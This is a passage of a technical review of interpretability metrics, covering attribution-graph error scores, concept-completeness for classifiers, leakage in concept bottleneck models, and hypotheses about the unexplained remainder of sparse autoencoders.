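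They then build a *local* replacement model for each prompt, which adds the missing error back at every layer and token. It also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from each earlier one, and the normalisation scaling factors at their values in the original model. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever the latents miss.

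An attribution graph shows the local replacement model's computation. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the errors and the most likely output tokens. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, and a latent's incoming edges add up to its value before the firing threshold is applied. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't include what produced the errors. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs for models that already have transcoders.

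### Two scores for the errors in a graph

To measure how much of a graph depends on errors, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the strength of a path is the product of its edges, and

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes. The influence $I_t$ of a node $t$ is the total strength of its paths to the output, and the output itself has an influence of 1. (When a graph has several output tokens, the researchers weight them by probability.) The scores are

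$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\left(1 - \sum_{e} A_{te}\right)}{\sum_t I_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{\text{tokens } s} I_s$$

where $t$ runs over the nodes that have inputs and $e$ over the error nodes. The **graph completeness score** is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of errors, weighted by the node's influence. The **graph replacement score** is the share of the output's input that one can trace back to the prompt through latents alone.

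Suppose a graph has one input token, two latents, one error node and one output. Latent 1 receives 4 from the token. Latent 2 receives 3 from latent 1 and 2 from the error. The output receives 5 from latent 2, 3 from latent 1 and −2 from the error.

| Node | Rescaled inputs | Influence on the output | Share of input not from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 latent 2, 0.3 latent 1, 0.2 error | 1 | 0.8 |
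| Latent 2 | 0.6 latent 1, 0.4 error | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Latent 1 | 1.0 token | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Error | none | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 | |
| Token | none | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 | |

The completeness score is $(0.8 + 0.3 + 0.6)/2.1$, or 0.81, and the replacement score is 0.60. Latent 2 gets 40 percent of its input from the error, but completeness counts all of latent 2's contribution to the output as explained. The replacement score excludes the part that began in the error. Both measures ignore signs, so the error's −2 counts as much as +2 would, although it lowers the output's score.

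A real graph has almost the same scores as this example. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from the cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the completeness score is 0.78 but the replacement score is only 0.37.

The length of the paths probably explains most of that difference. If every node got a share $c$ of its input from sources other than errors, a path of $n$ steps would keep a share of $c^n$. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. Paths are shorter with the cross-layer transcoder because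 each latent can write to many layers at once, so errors have fewer places to enter.

Neither score depends on labels, so both overstate the share that people can describe. If nobody could label latent 2 in the invented graph and we counted it as an error, the replacement score would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and the completeness score from 0.81 to 0.46. Ameisen and colleagues do something similar when they prune a graph, counting the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default setting of 55, and 0.58 with 27. They don't score the simplified diagrams in the paper, which often leave out necessary but uninteresting latents, such as one indicating that a prompt is about mathematics.

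The labels in these graphs can also be wrong. Addition is an unusually good test, because the researchers could plot each latent's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots revealed numerous mistakes in the labels they had given the same latents based on passages of text. For example, they had labelled one latent as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

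### How often the graphs were satisfying

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million latents. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a judgement they say is difficult to quantify. Their published case studies are all successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

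In some failed traces, errors hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the latents for refusal got their input. Such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data, and ordinary prompts may have fewer errors. But someone looking for hidden behaviour would be especially interested in unusual prompts.

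A mechanism can also appear to be absent because the transcoder has no latent for it. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for the planned rhyme word, active before the line began, in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the planned word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that failing to find a problem in a model using their methods would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

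### Graphs with few errors that miss the mechanism

Both graph scores measure errors in reconstructing the MLP outputs, so they can be high even when the important step happens in attention. An edge that passes through an attention head includes the head's attention weight as a fixed multiplier. If a latent with an activation of 2 connects through a head with an attention weight of 0.9, and the rest of the connection has a strength of 1, the edge is 1.8. With an attention weight of 0.05, it would be 0.1. The graph doesn't show why the weight was 0.9, and this gap doesn't count as error in either score.

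Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that fires on the tokens after "(B)", but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

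The graphs also normally show only active latents, although it can matter that a latent is inactive. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and latents for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know which latents were inactive. The researchers found these by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

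Even a perfect reconstruction could come from a different computation than the model's. For a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately on each layer showed a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen latents, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into latents in layer 1, and its graph doesn't show the mutual strengthening. If the original model does work the way the per-layer transcoders showed, the shorter graph describes the mechanism less accurately despite its better replacement score.

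Experiments on the original model can test for such differences. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs are roughly right, but part of the agreement is automatic because the tests held attention fixed, as the graphs do. The direct effect of one latent on another then nearly has to match the edge between them. The effects at later steps are more informative.

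The researchers also compared how the original model and the local replacement model respond to a change in an activation. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The local replacement model keeps its error terms constant, while in the original model whatever those terms stand for can also change.

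### Tracing attention and reducing the share of errors

An attention score depends on two vectors, one from the token that is looking (the query) and one from the token it looks at (the key). For a single head, it is $x_q^\top W x_k$ for some matrix $W$. Splitting both vectors into latents and errors gives

$$\left(\sum_i a_i d_i + e_q\right)^{\!\top} W \left(\sum_j b_j d_j + e_k\right) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, d_i^\top W d_j + \text{terms with } e_q \text{ or } e_k$$

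where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are activations and each $d$ is a latent's direction. Ameisen and colleagues propose attributing attention to pairs of latents in this way. In the example about Aunt Sally, one important pair should be "this word is Aunt" on the query side and "the word before was Aunt" on the key side.

The number of pairs is a practical difficulty. With 100 active latents at each token, each head has 10,000 latent pairs for every two tokens, and a behaviour may be spread across several heads. Errors also matter more here, because they can be in either vector. If latents accounted for 90 percent of each vector's contribution, pairs without error would account for only about 81 percent of the score.

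Ameisen and colleagues reduced the share of MLP errors most by moving from separate to cross-layer transcoders. Adding latents also helped, with diminishing returns, but the latents became more specific. For example, no latent was active on all twelve prompts that the researchers wrote for Haiku to complete with "during". They often had to group related latents by hand to see a mechanism. The largest transcoders also seemed to agree slightly less with the original model when the researchers changed an activation.

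*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups latents automatically, which reduces the work of labelling them. But it starts from a finished graph, so it can't recover anything that passes through an error node.

The scores can also rise without better reconstruction. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests a nested dictionary, with latents for whole turns of a conversation as well as for single tokens, and measures completeness and replacement on graphs from 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The nested dictionary reconstructed single tokens slightly worse than an ordinary one, with a normalised error of 0.167 instead of 0.162, but its latents scored better than ordinary latents combined over each turn afterwards. At least for long conversations, the share of a circuit that runs through errors therefore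 depends on whether the latents cover the right stretch of text as well as on the size of the errors.

Researchers can also avoid using a dictionary by training a network that is easier to trace. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse and attention-sparse training among the methods that build interpretability into a model. Weight-sparse training holds most of a network's weights at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Researchers can then trace circuits through the network's own neurons without replacing anything, so there is no reconstruction error and no error node. The neurons may still lack labels, though, and a circuit can still miss an OR partner or a silent unit. Training a new network also doesn't reduce the errors in a circuit traced through an existing model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

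## Concept-completeness scores for classifiers

An image classifier or a sentiment classifier has few possible answers. Researchers can therefore ask a simpler question about it than about a language model, which is whether the concepts they have found in it carry enough information to reproduce its decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this question into a score. Their concept completeness measures how much of a classifier's accuracy one can regain from a set of concept scores alone. (Circuit completeness, in contrast, concerns what a model can still do without the circuit.)

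### From concept scores back to accuracy

Yeh and colleagues cut the classifier $f$ in two at an intermediate layer. The first part turns an input into an activation vector, and the second part, $h$, turns that vector into a probability for each class. A concept is a direction in the space of activation vectors. They compute the score in three steps:

1. They take the dot product of the activation with each concept's direction and set values below a threshold to zero. This gives the concept scores $v_c(x)$.
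2. They train a map $g$ that turns the concept scores into a substitute activation vector.
3. They pass the substitute to $h$ and measure how often the resulting answer is correct.

The completeness of the set is

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\right] - a_r}{P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right] - a_r}$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\sup_g$ means that $g$ is the best possible map. In their experiments, $g$ is a small neural network with 500 hidden units.

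Suppose a classifier sorts photos into four kinds of animal and is right 85 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. If the best map from the concept scores reaches 70 percent accuracy, completeness is $(70 - 25)/(85 - 25)$, or 0.75. Simply dividing 70 by 85 would give 0.82, but that method would give even a useless set of concepts a score of 0.29 instead of 0.

Some papers define completeness differently. *GCExplainer* (2021) uses the plain accuracy of a classifier, such as a decision tree, that predicts the label from the concepts. Under this definition, the concepts in the animal example would score 0.70, and a useless set would score 0.25.

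Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a film-review classifier that is right 90 percent of the time. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, predictions made from the four concepts alone are right 88.8 percent of the time. Two of the concepts respond mostly to negative phrases and two to positive ones.

They also tested whether the method finds the right concepts, using images with up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. Users saw the image patches closest to each concept a method had found and named the shape the patches had in common. The eight users who judged the completeness-based method named all five relevant shapes, while users of the other methods found between 2.75 and 3.9 on average. The completeness-based method also rewards concepts whose nearest examples resemble each other, so the result doesn't show that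 a high completeness score alone is enough to find the right concepts.

### Sharing the score among the concepts

To find out how much each concept contributes, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With $m$ concepts in the set $C$, concept $i$ receives

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{(m - |S| - 1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\left[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\right]$$

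This is the average rise in completeness when concept $i$ joins the set, taken over every order in which one could add the concepts. The shares add up to the completeness of the whole set, two interchangeable concepts get equal shares, and a concept that never raises the score gets nothing. With two concepts, A and B, there are only two orders to average:

| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Share of A | Share of B |
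|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds something | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| B duplicates A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neither helps alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, A adds 0.40 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, for an average of 0.425. In the second row, removing either concept alone would change nothing, so a researcher who only removed one at a time would give both a score of zero. The third row is an "exclusive or", where the answer is yes if exactly one of the two concepts is present. Yeh and colleagues use a version with more variables to show that a set can contain all but one of the variables a model depends on and still have a completeness of 0.

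The number of subsets doubles with each added concept. The 53 animal concepts have about $9 \times 10^{15}$ subsets, so the researchers estimate the shares by regression. For the film reviews, the printed shares are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.901 instead of the 0.97 they should. The estimation may be the reason, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

### What the learned map can do by itself

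The map $g$ is a neural network, and it can do much of the classification itself. If every class has some activation vector that makes $h$ choose it, a flexible enough $g$ could predict the class from the concept scores and output the matching vector. Then $h$ places no constraint on the result, and the score measures whether *any* classifier could predict the label from the concept scores. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the numerator as the accuracy of the best possible classifier that has only the concept scores.

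The map $g$ also receives more than one number per concept, because Yeh and colleagues compute the scores separately for each part of an input. For film reviews, a part is ten consecutive words. If a review had 40 parts, $g$ would receive 160 numbers for the four concepts, and these numbers would show where in the review each concept occurs.

With enough concepts, even random directions lose nothing. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove this for a classifier that is a linear function of a $d$-dimensional activation, $w^\top z + b$. If one replaces the activation with its dot products with $k$ random directions and fits a new linear classifier to those, the average squared difference between the two classifiers' outputs is at most

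$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. The second case is just algebra: $d$ random directions give $d$ independent equations in $d$ unknowns, so a linear layer can solve for the original activation. A classifier with 512-dimensional activations would therefore have a completeness of at least 1 for any 512 random directions, although none of them means anything.

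Srivastava and colleagues respond by limiting how many concepts each class may use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer. The table gives test accuracy at an NEC of 5 for random directions and for two methods that use named concepts. LF-CBM takes its concepts from a language model, and VLG-CBM also checks them against the images with an object detector.

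| Images | Network | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 10 classes | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit lowers the random scores a lot in the first three rows, but in the last row random directions beat LF-CBM by 15 points. The final layer can still use about five useful directions for each species from a pool of 512, so meaningless concepts can predict well even when their number is limited.

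A short list of concepts can also misrepresent a model that uses many. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained without a limit on the number of concepts and kept only the five largest weights for each bird species. Depending on the method, between 49 and 98 percent of the predictions changed. Only 0.12 percent changed for their own model, because it already used about five concepts per class.

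### Information that a concept's name leaves out

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier built to pass this kind of test. One part of the network predicts named concepts, such as "striped wing", and another predicts the label from those predictions alone. The named concepts therefore seem to explain every decision.

But each prediction is a number, and its exact value can carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe. Suppose a model's score for "has wings" is 0.97 for every gull and 0.91 for every tern. Both scores correctly indicate wings, but the next part of the network can tell the species apart by checking whether the score is above 0.94. Researchers call this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes two properties that the representation of a concept can have. A sufficient representation has lost nothing that would help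 to predict the concept, and a minimal one carries no information about anything else. Training a network to predict concepts well makes its representation sufficient but not necessarily minimal.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures concept-task leakage with

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(p; y) - I(t; y)\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $t$ is the true value of a concept, $p$ is the model's prediction of it, $y$ is the label, $I$ is mutual information (how many bits of information one variable gives about another) and $H(y)$ is the entropy of the label. If gulls and terns are equally common, the label has 1 bit of entropy. The true value of "has wings" gives 0 bits about the species and the prediction gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 1. A second measure, inter-concept leakage, compares the mutual information between two predicted concepts with the mutual information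 between their true values.

Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 would remove the leakage in this example. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that rounding substantially lowered the accuracy of a plain bottleneck model on bird images. The drop isn't a clean estimate of leakage, because rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty, such as the difference between scores of 0.55 and 0.99.

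*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using only the true concepts. If that predictor reaches 80 percent and the model reaches 86, at least 6 points must come from something other than the named concepts. But a model that leaks could still score below 80 percent if it gets many concepts wrong, and so appear to have no leakage.

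Even when leakage is accurately measured as near zero, the concepts may not explain the decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run each, and reports concept-task leakage of 0.052 for the plain bottleneck model and 0.002 for the ECBM design. ECBM scores low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

Yeh and colleagues' concept scores are also unrounded numbers, so leakage raises completeness in the same way. A sparse autoencoder latent has the same weakness if its label describes when it fires but not how strongly.

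### Models with a residual channel

Few lists of concepts contain everything a task requires, so many designs add a residual channel, or side channel, that carries unnamed information from the input to the final prediction. It plays a similar role to the error nodes in a traced circuit. Researchers can switch it off and see how much accuracy falls, which seems to directly measure what the named concepts leave out.

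Suppose a model is right 86 percent of the time with the channel and 78 percent with the channel fixed at one value for all inputs. The 8-point drop could mean that the channel carries information the concepts lack. The channel could also carry a combination of concepts that the final layer can't compute. For example, a linear layer can't compute the exclusive or of concepts A and B from A and B alone, but it can if the channel supplies "A without B" and "B without A". Or the model may have learned to use the channel for information it could also have gotten from the concepts.

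Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, found evidence for the last two explanations. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the prediction stays the same when the channel no longer depends on the input:

$$\text{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{1}\left(y_x = \bar{y}_x\right)\right]$$

Here $y_x$ is the normal prediction and $\bar{y}_x$ the one without the channel's information. (They illustrate its precision with a score of 60 percent on 1,000 inputs and give a 95 percent interval of 58 to 62, but the inequality they use gives about 56 to 64.)

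One of their tasks is to add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits themselves, so they are sufficient without the channel, but models trained only for accuracy still used it heavily. With a penalty for depending on the channel, models with a flexible final part became accurate without it, while those with a linear final part could be accurate or independent of the channel but not both. On a set of face photos where the concepts are not sufficient, the penalty lowered one linear model's accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 percent and moved much of its weight from unnamed channel neurons to concepts such as "Gray Hair". A channel's contribution therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on what the concepts lack.

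*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) provides some evidence that a residual channel can also carry information missing from the concept list. On animal images with an incomplete list of concepts, models with a residual channel beat a linear classifier given the true concept values. On datasets with complete lists, the gains over existing models were small. We would expect this pattern if the channel fills gaps in the list. However, the linear classifier is a weak upper limit on what the listed concepts can predict, because the channel could also have supplied combinations of those concepts.

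Debot and Marra also discuss a different "completeness score", by Havasi and others, which divides the information the concepts give about the label by the information the concepts and the input give together. If these are 1.5 bits and 2 bits, the score is 0.75. A model can score 1 even if it ignores its concepts, for example when the concepts suffice for the task but the final layer gives zero weight to everything except one channel neuron.

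Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with a similar structure that the company Guide Labs trained with annotations for more than 33,000 concepts. A module just before the output splits the score of every possible next token exactly into contributions from concepts and a residual. The researchers report that larger models route more of their prediction through concepts and less through the residual, and that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the company's own measurements. A developer could raise the concepts' share to 100 percent by deleting the residual, even if that made the model's predictions much worse, so the share means little unless the model's performance is reported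 with it.

### Matching latents to human annotations

None of these scores tests whether a direction matches the concept it is named after. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, test this for sparse autoencoders trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They use bird photos that people have already annotated with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and photos of everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object.

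For each attribute, the researchers look for a group of up to three latents that together fire on the photos that have it. They pick the latent that fits best, set aside the photos it covers, and repeat with the remaining photos. The group counts as active if any of its latents fires, and its score is the F1 between its activity and the annotations. Larger dictionaries get higher scores by chance because they offer more latents to choose from. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, much as others have used random dictionaries to check labels in language models.

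A latent could also match an attribute only because the two tend to occur together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photos that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose breast changes from solid to spotted. Their final collection has 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs in which one kind of object disappears. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity of the latents matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed one, the score is

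$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If the "spotted" group switches on in 40 percent of the pairs and the "solid" group switches off in 30 percent, with no changes the other way, the score is $0.4 - (-0.3) = 0.7$. Both this score and the matching score were much lower for untrained autoencoders and for random activations.

Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse in a comparison of sizes from 128 to 4,096 latents. For CLIP on bird photos, the matching score peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK dictionaries and at 256 for Matryoshka dictionaries. The matching score for TopK dictionaries kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but their score on the edited photos peaked early and then dropped sharply. For CLIP on everyday scenes, matching improved with size, but the score on the edited photos eventually fell for three of the four designs.

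Larger dictionaries did not always score worse. Matryoshka dictionaries for the scenes kept improving up to 2,048 latents, JumpReLU dictionaries lost little on the birds, and the declines were milder with DINOv2. Overfitting may explain part of the decline. On the bird photos, reconstruction error on test images rose with dictionary size for BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, which suggests that there were too few photos for so many latents.

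The annotations also limit the result. One group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" fired on birds with orange underparts. These activations count as errors, although the latents clearly track orange. A latent also can't match an attribute that nobody annotated. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents represent low-level or background properties that matter to the image model, but they haven't tested this.

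### Enough for the label, but not an account of the computation

Concept completeness shows that the label is predictable from the concepts, which isn't the same as showing how the classifier reaches it. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) makes this easy to see for a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no classifier. With both coded as +1 and −1, the accuracy in the numerator, measured against the classifier's own output $h(x)$, becomes

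$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = \pm 1}\left|\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\right| P(c(x) = \ell)$$

Suppose a concept is present in half of the inputs, and the classifier answers yes to 90 percent of the inputs with it and 40 percent of those without it. If yes counts as 1 and no as −1, the average answers are 0.8 and −0.2, and the formula gives 0.75. This is the accuracy of predicting the classifier's answer by guessing yes when the concept is present and no when it is absent. The formula doesn't measure whether the classifier uses the concept.

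A concept can have a completeness score of 1 even if the classifier doesn't use it. Suppose a network detects zebras, and one of its layers holds one number for hooves and another for stripes. In the test photos, every zebra shows both and no other animal shows either. The rest of the network uses only the hooves number. If a researcher's only concept is "stripes", the map $g$ can copy the stripes score into the place for hooves, and the network will then classify every photo correctly. The completeness of "stripes" is therefore 1, even though deleting the stripes number from the original network would not change its answers.

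A sparse autoencoder's decoder has less freedom than $g$ because it is trained to rebuild the activation, not to predict the label. In the zebra network, a reconstruction from the stripes latent alone would give every photo the same hooves number, and the network's accuracy would fall to chance. Loss recovered is therefore a stricter test than completeness of whether the network can use the information the concepts provide.

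Yeh and colleagues tested the influence of concepts by adding five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every film review. The average prediction, on a scale where 1 is positive, was 0.516 before the additions. It fell to 0.103 and 0.364 for the two negative concepts and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 for the two positive ones. This shows that such phrases affect the classifier, but phrases containing words like "awful" would affect it whatever direction the network used to represent them.

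They also suggest that when concepts that make no sense to people get a very high completeness score, the network may rely on concepts that are hard to explain. The result on random directions gives a simpler reason for such a score, since enough meaningless directions can carry all the information in a layer even if the network's own variables have ordinary names.

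## Whether the unlabelled part is artifact, noise or real structure

Latents without an accurate label, dense latents that resist description and the reconstruction error together form a remainder, and there are three main hypotheses about what it is:

- The artifact hypothesis is that the network uses variables people could describe briefly, but the dictionary cuts them up badly or misses them. A better dictionary would turn the remainder into latents with accurate labels.
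- The noise hypothesis is that later layers use nothing in the remainder, so there is nothing to describe.
- The structure hypothesis is that later layers do use what is in the remainder, but a list of separate latents with one fixed label each can't express it.

The unlabelled part could easily be a mixture of artifact, noise and real structure, in which case each hypothesis would apply to some share of it. The three hypotheses predict different results for four tests.

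| Test | Artifact | Noise | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the dictionary from another seed | New latents divide the same variables differently | Unlabelled latents have nothing in common across seeds | The same subspace or curve returns, covered by different latents |
| Write better labels for the same latents | Labels improve, but need many exceptions | No label predicts firing on new text | Labels improve if they can mention the context or other latents |
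| Replace the remainder with its average | Predictions get worse | Predictions hardly change | Predictions get worse in specific ways |
| Train a larger or better dictionary | A larger one finds missing variables, and a better one earns accurate labels | The error levels off | The error keeps falling slowly as narrow latents cover a curve or subspace |

Retraining with a different seed changes the latents under all three hypotheses, so seed dependence alone does little to distinguish them. The artifact and real-structure hypotheses are especially hard to tell apart because they differ mainly on whether a better dictionary exists, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

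### Dictionaries that split, merge and absorb

The artifact argument has three steps:

1. The network's own variables are mostly sparse directions with short descriptions.
2. Training rewards a dictionary for accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and a dictionary can achieve this without matching those variables.
3. A method that did match them would therefore produce latents with more accurate labels.

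There is strong evidence that training distorts the variables. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on vectors generated from four features with perpendicular directions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one feature, present on 5 percent of inputs, occur only with another, present on 25 percent. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rare one was present, and the latent for the rare feature took on the combined direction of both. Reconstruction stayed perfect, while the average number of active latents per input for the pair fell from 0.30 to 0.25.

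The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. One latent at layer 3 detects words that begin with S with an F1 of 0.81, but, as described earlier, it doesn't fire on "short". The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect words beginning with S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of that direction as the main latent does. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter, switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent. The effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent.

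Chanin and colleagues count an absorption when all the main latents for a letter miss a token that the linear classifier gets right, and one other latent, aligned with the classifier, has by far the largest effect on the spelling. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the classifier gets right. It probably understates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so training a larger dictionary of the same kind makes the problem worse.

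Feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace a broad one, is less harmful. For example, one dictionary has a latent that fires on tokens beginning with a capital L and another on tokens beginning with a lowercase l, and both are easy to label.

Absorption leaves much of the remainder unexplained, however. It produces latents whose labels have odd exceptions, but the latent that does the absorbing can still have a good label, such as "short". In the toy model it causes no reconstruction error, so it doesn't explain why dictionaries fail to rebuild activations. Paulo and Belrose doubt that it explains most seed dependence, because longer training and fewer active latents increase absorption but make dictionaries from different seeds more alike.

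### Whether there is a correct list to find

The last step of the artifact argument assumes that there is a correct list of variables for a better dictionary to match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its entries don't break down into simpler ones). They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the smaller dictionary's error, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it raises the error, the latent overlaps with some already in the smaller dictionary, and the researchers replace those with it.

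In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 Small, 657 latents in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterpart has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs. For the larger dictionary, the difference was 0.29. Some of a small dictionary's error therefore comes from variables it has no latent for, as the artifact hypothesis predicts. But both dictionaries are tiny, and the comparison didn't include very large ones, whose remaining error might have a different cause.

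To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that respond to scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Training for sparsity encourages latents that combine features in this way. A dictionary for coloured shapes can have three latents for colours and three for shapes, with two active at a time, or nine for the combinations, with one active. The nine-latent version is sparser but describes the coloured shapes no better.

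The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance of the directions. GPT-4o-mini matched descriptions of the pieces to the right latent 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing, but the four wrong options were random latents, which makes the test fairly easy. Neither result shows whether the network uses "Einstein" as one variable or as several, because later layers can use a direction as a unit even if it is a sum of other directions.

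Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. This supports the artifact hypothesis because it is further evidence that dictionaries distort what they describe. It also weakens the hypothesis, because without a correct list, "a better dictionary" can only mean one that suits a particular task better. Someone studying sentiment and someone studying grammar might then reasonably prefer different lists.

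### How much of the remainder could be noise

The noise argument is that reconstruction error has a floor because some of the network's activity is unstructured and has little effect on the output. Several earlier findings fit this account. For example, switching off the latents that appeared in only one of many retrained GPT-2 dictionaries did much less harm than switching off the stable ones.

But an error floor doesn't show that the remainder is noise, because dense or curved variables could produce one too. It is also hard to show that the error doesn't matter, because restoring either its linear or its nonlinear part improved predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. A small average effect would be weak evidence that the error doesn't matter, because an average can hide a variable that matters only in rare texts.

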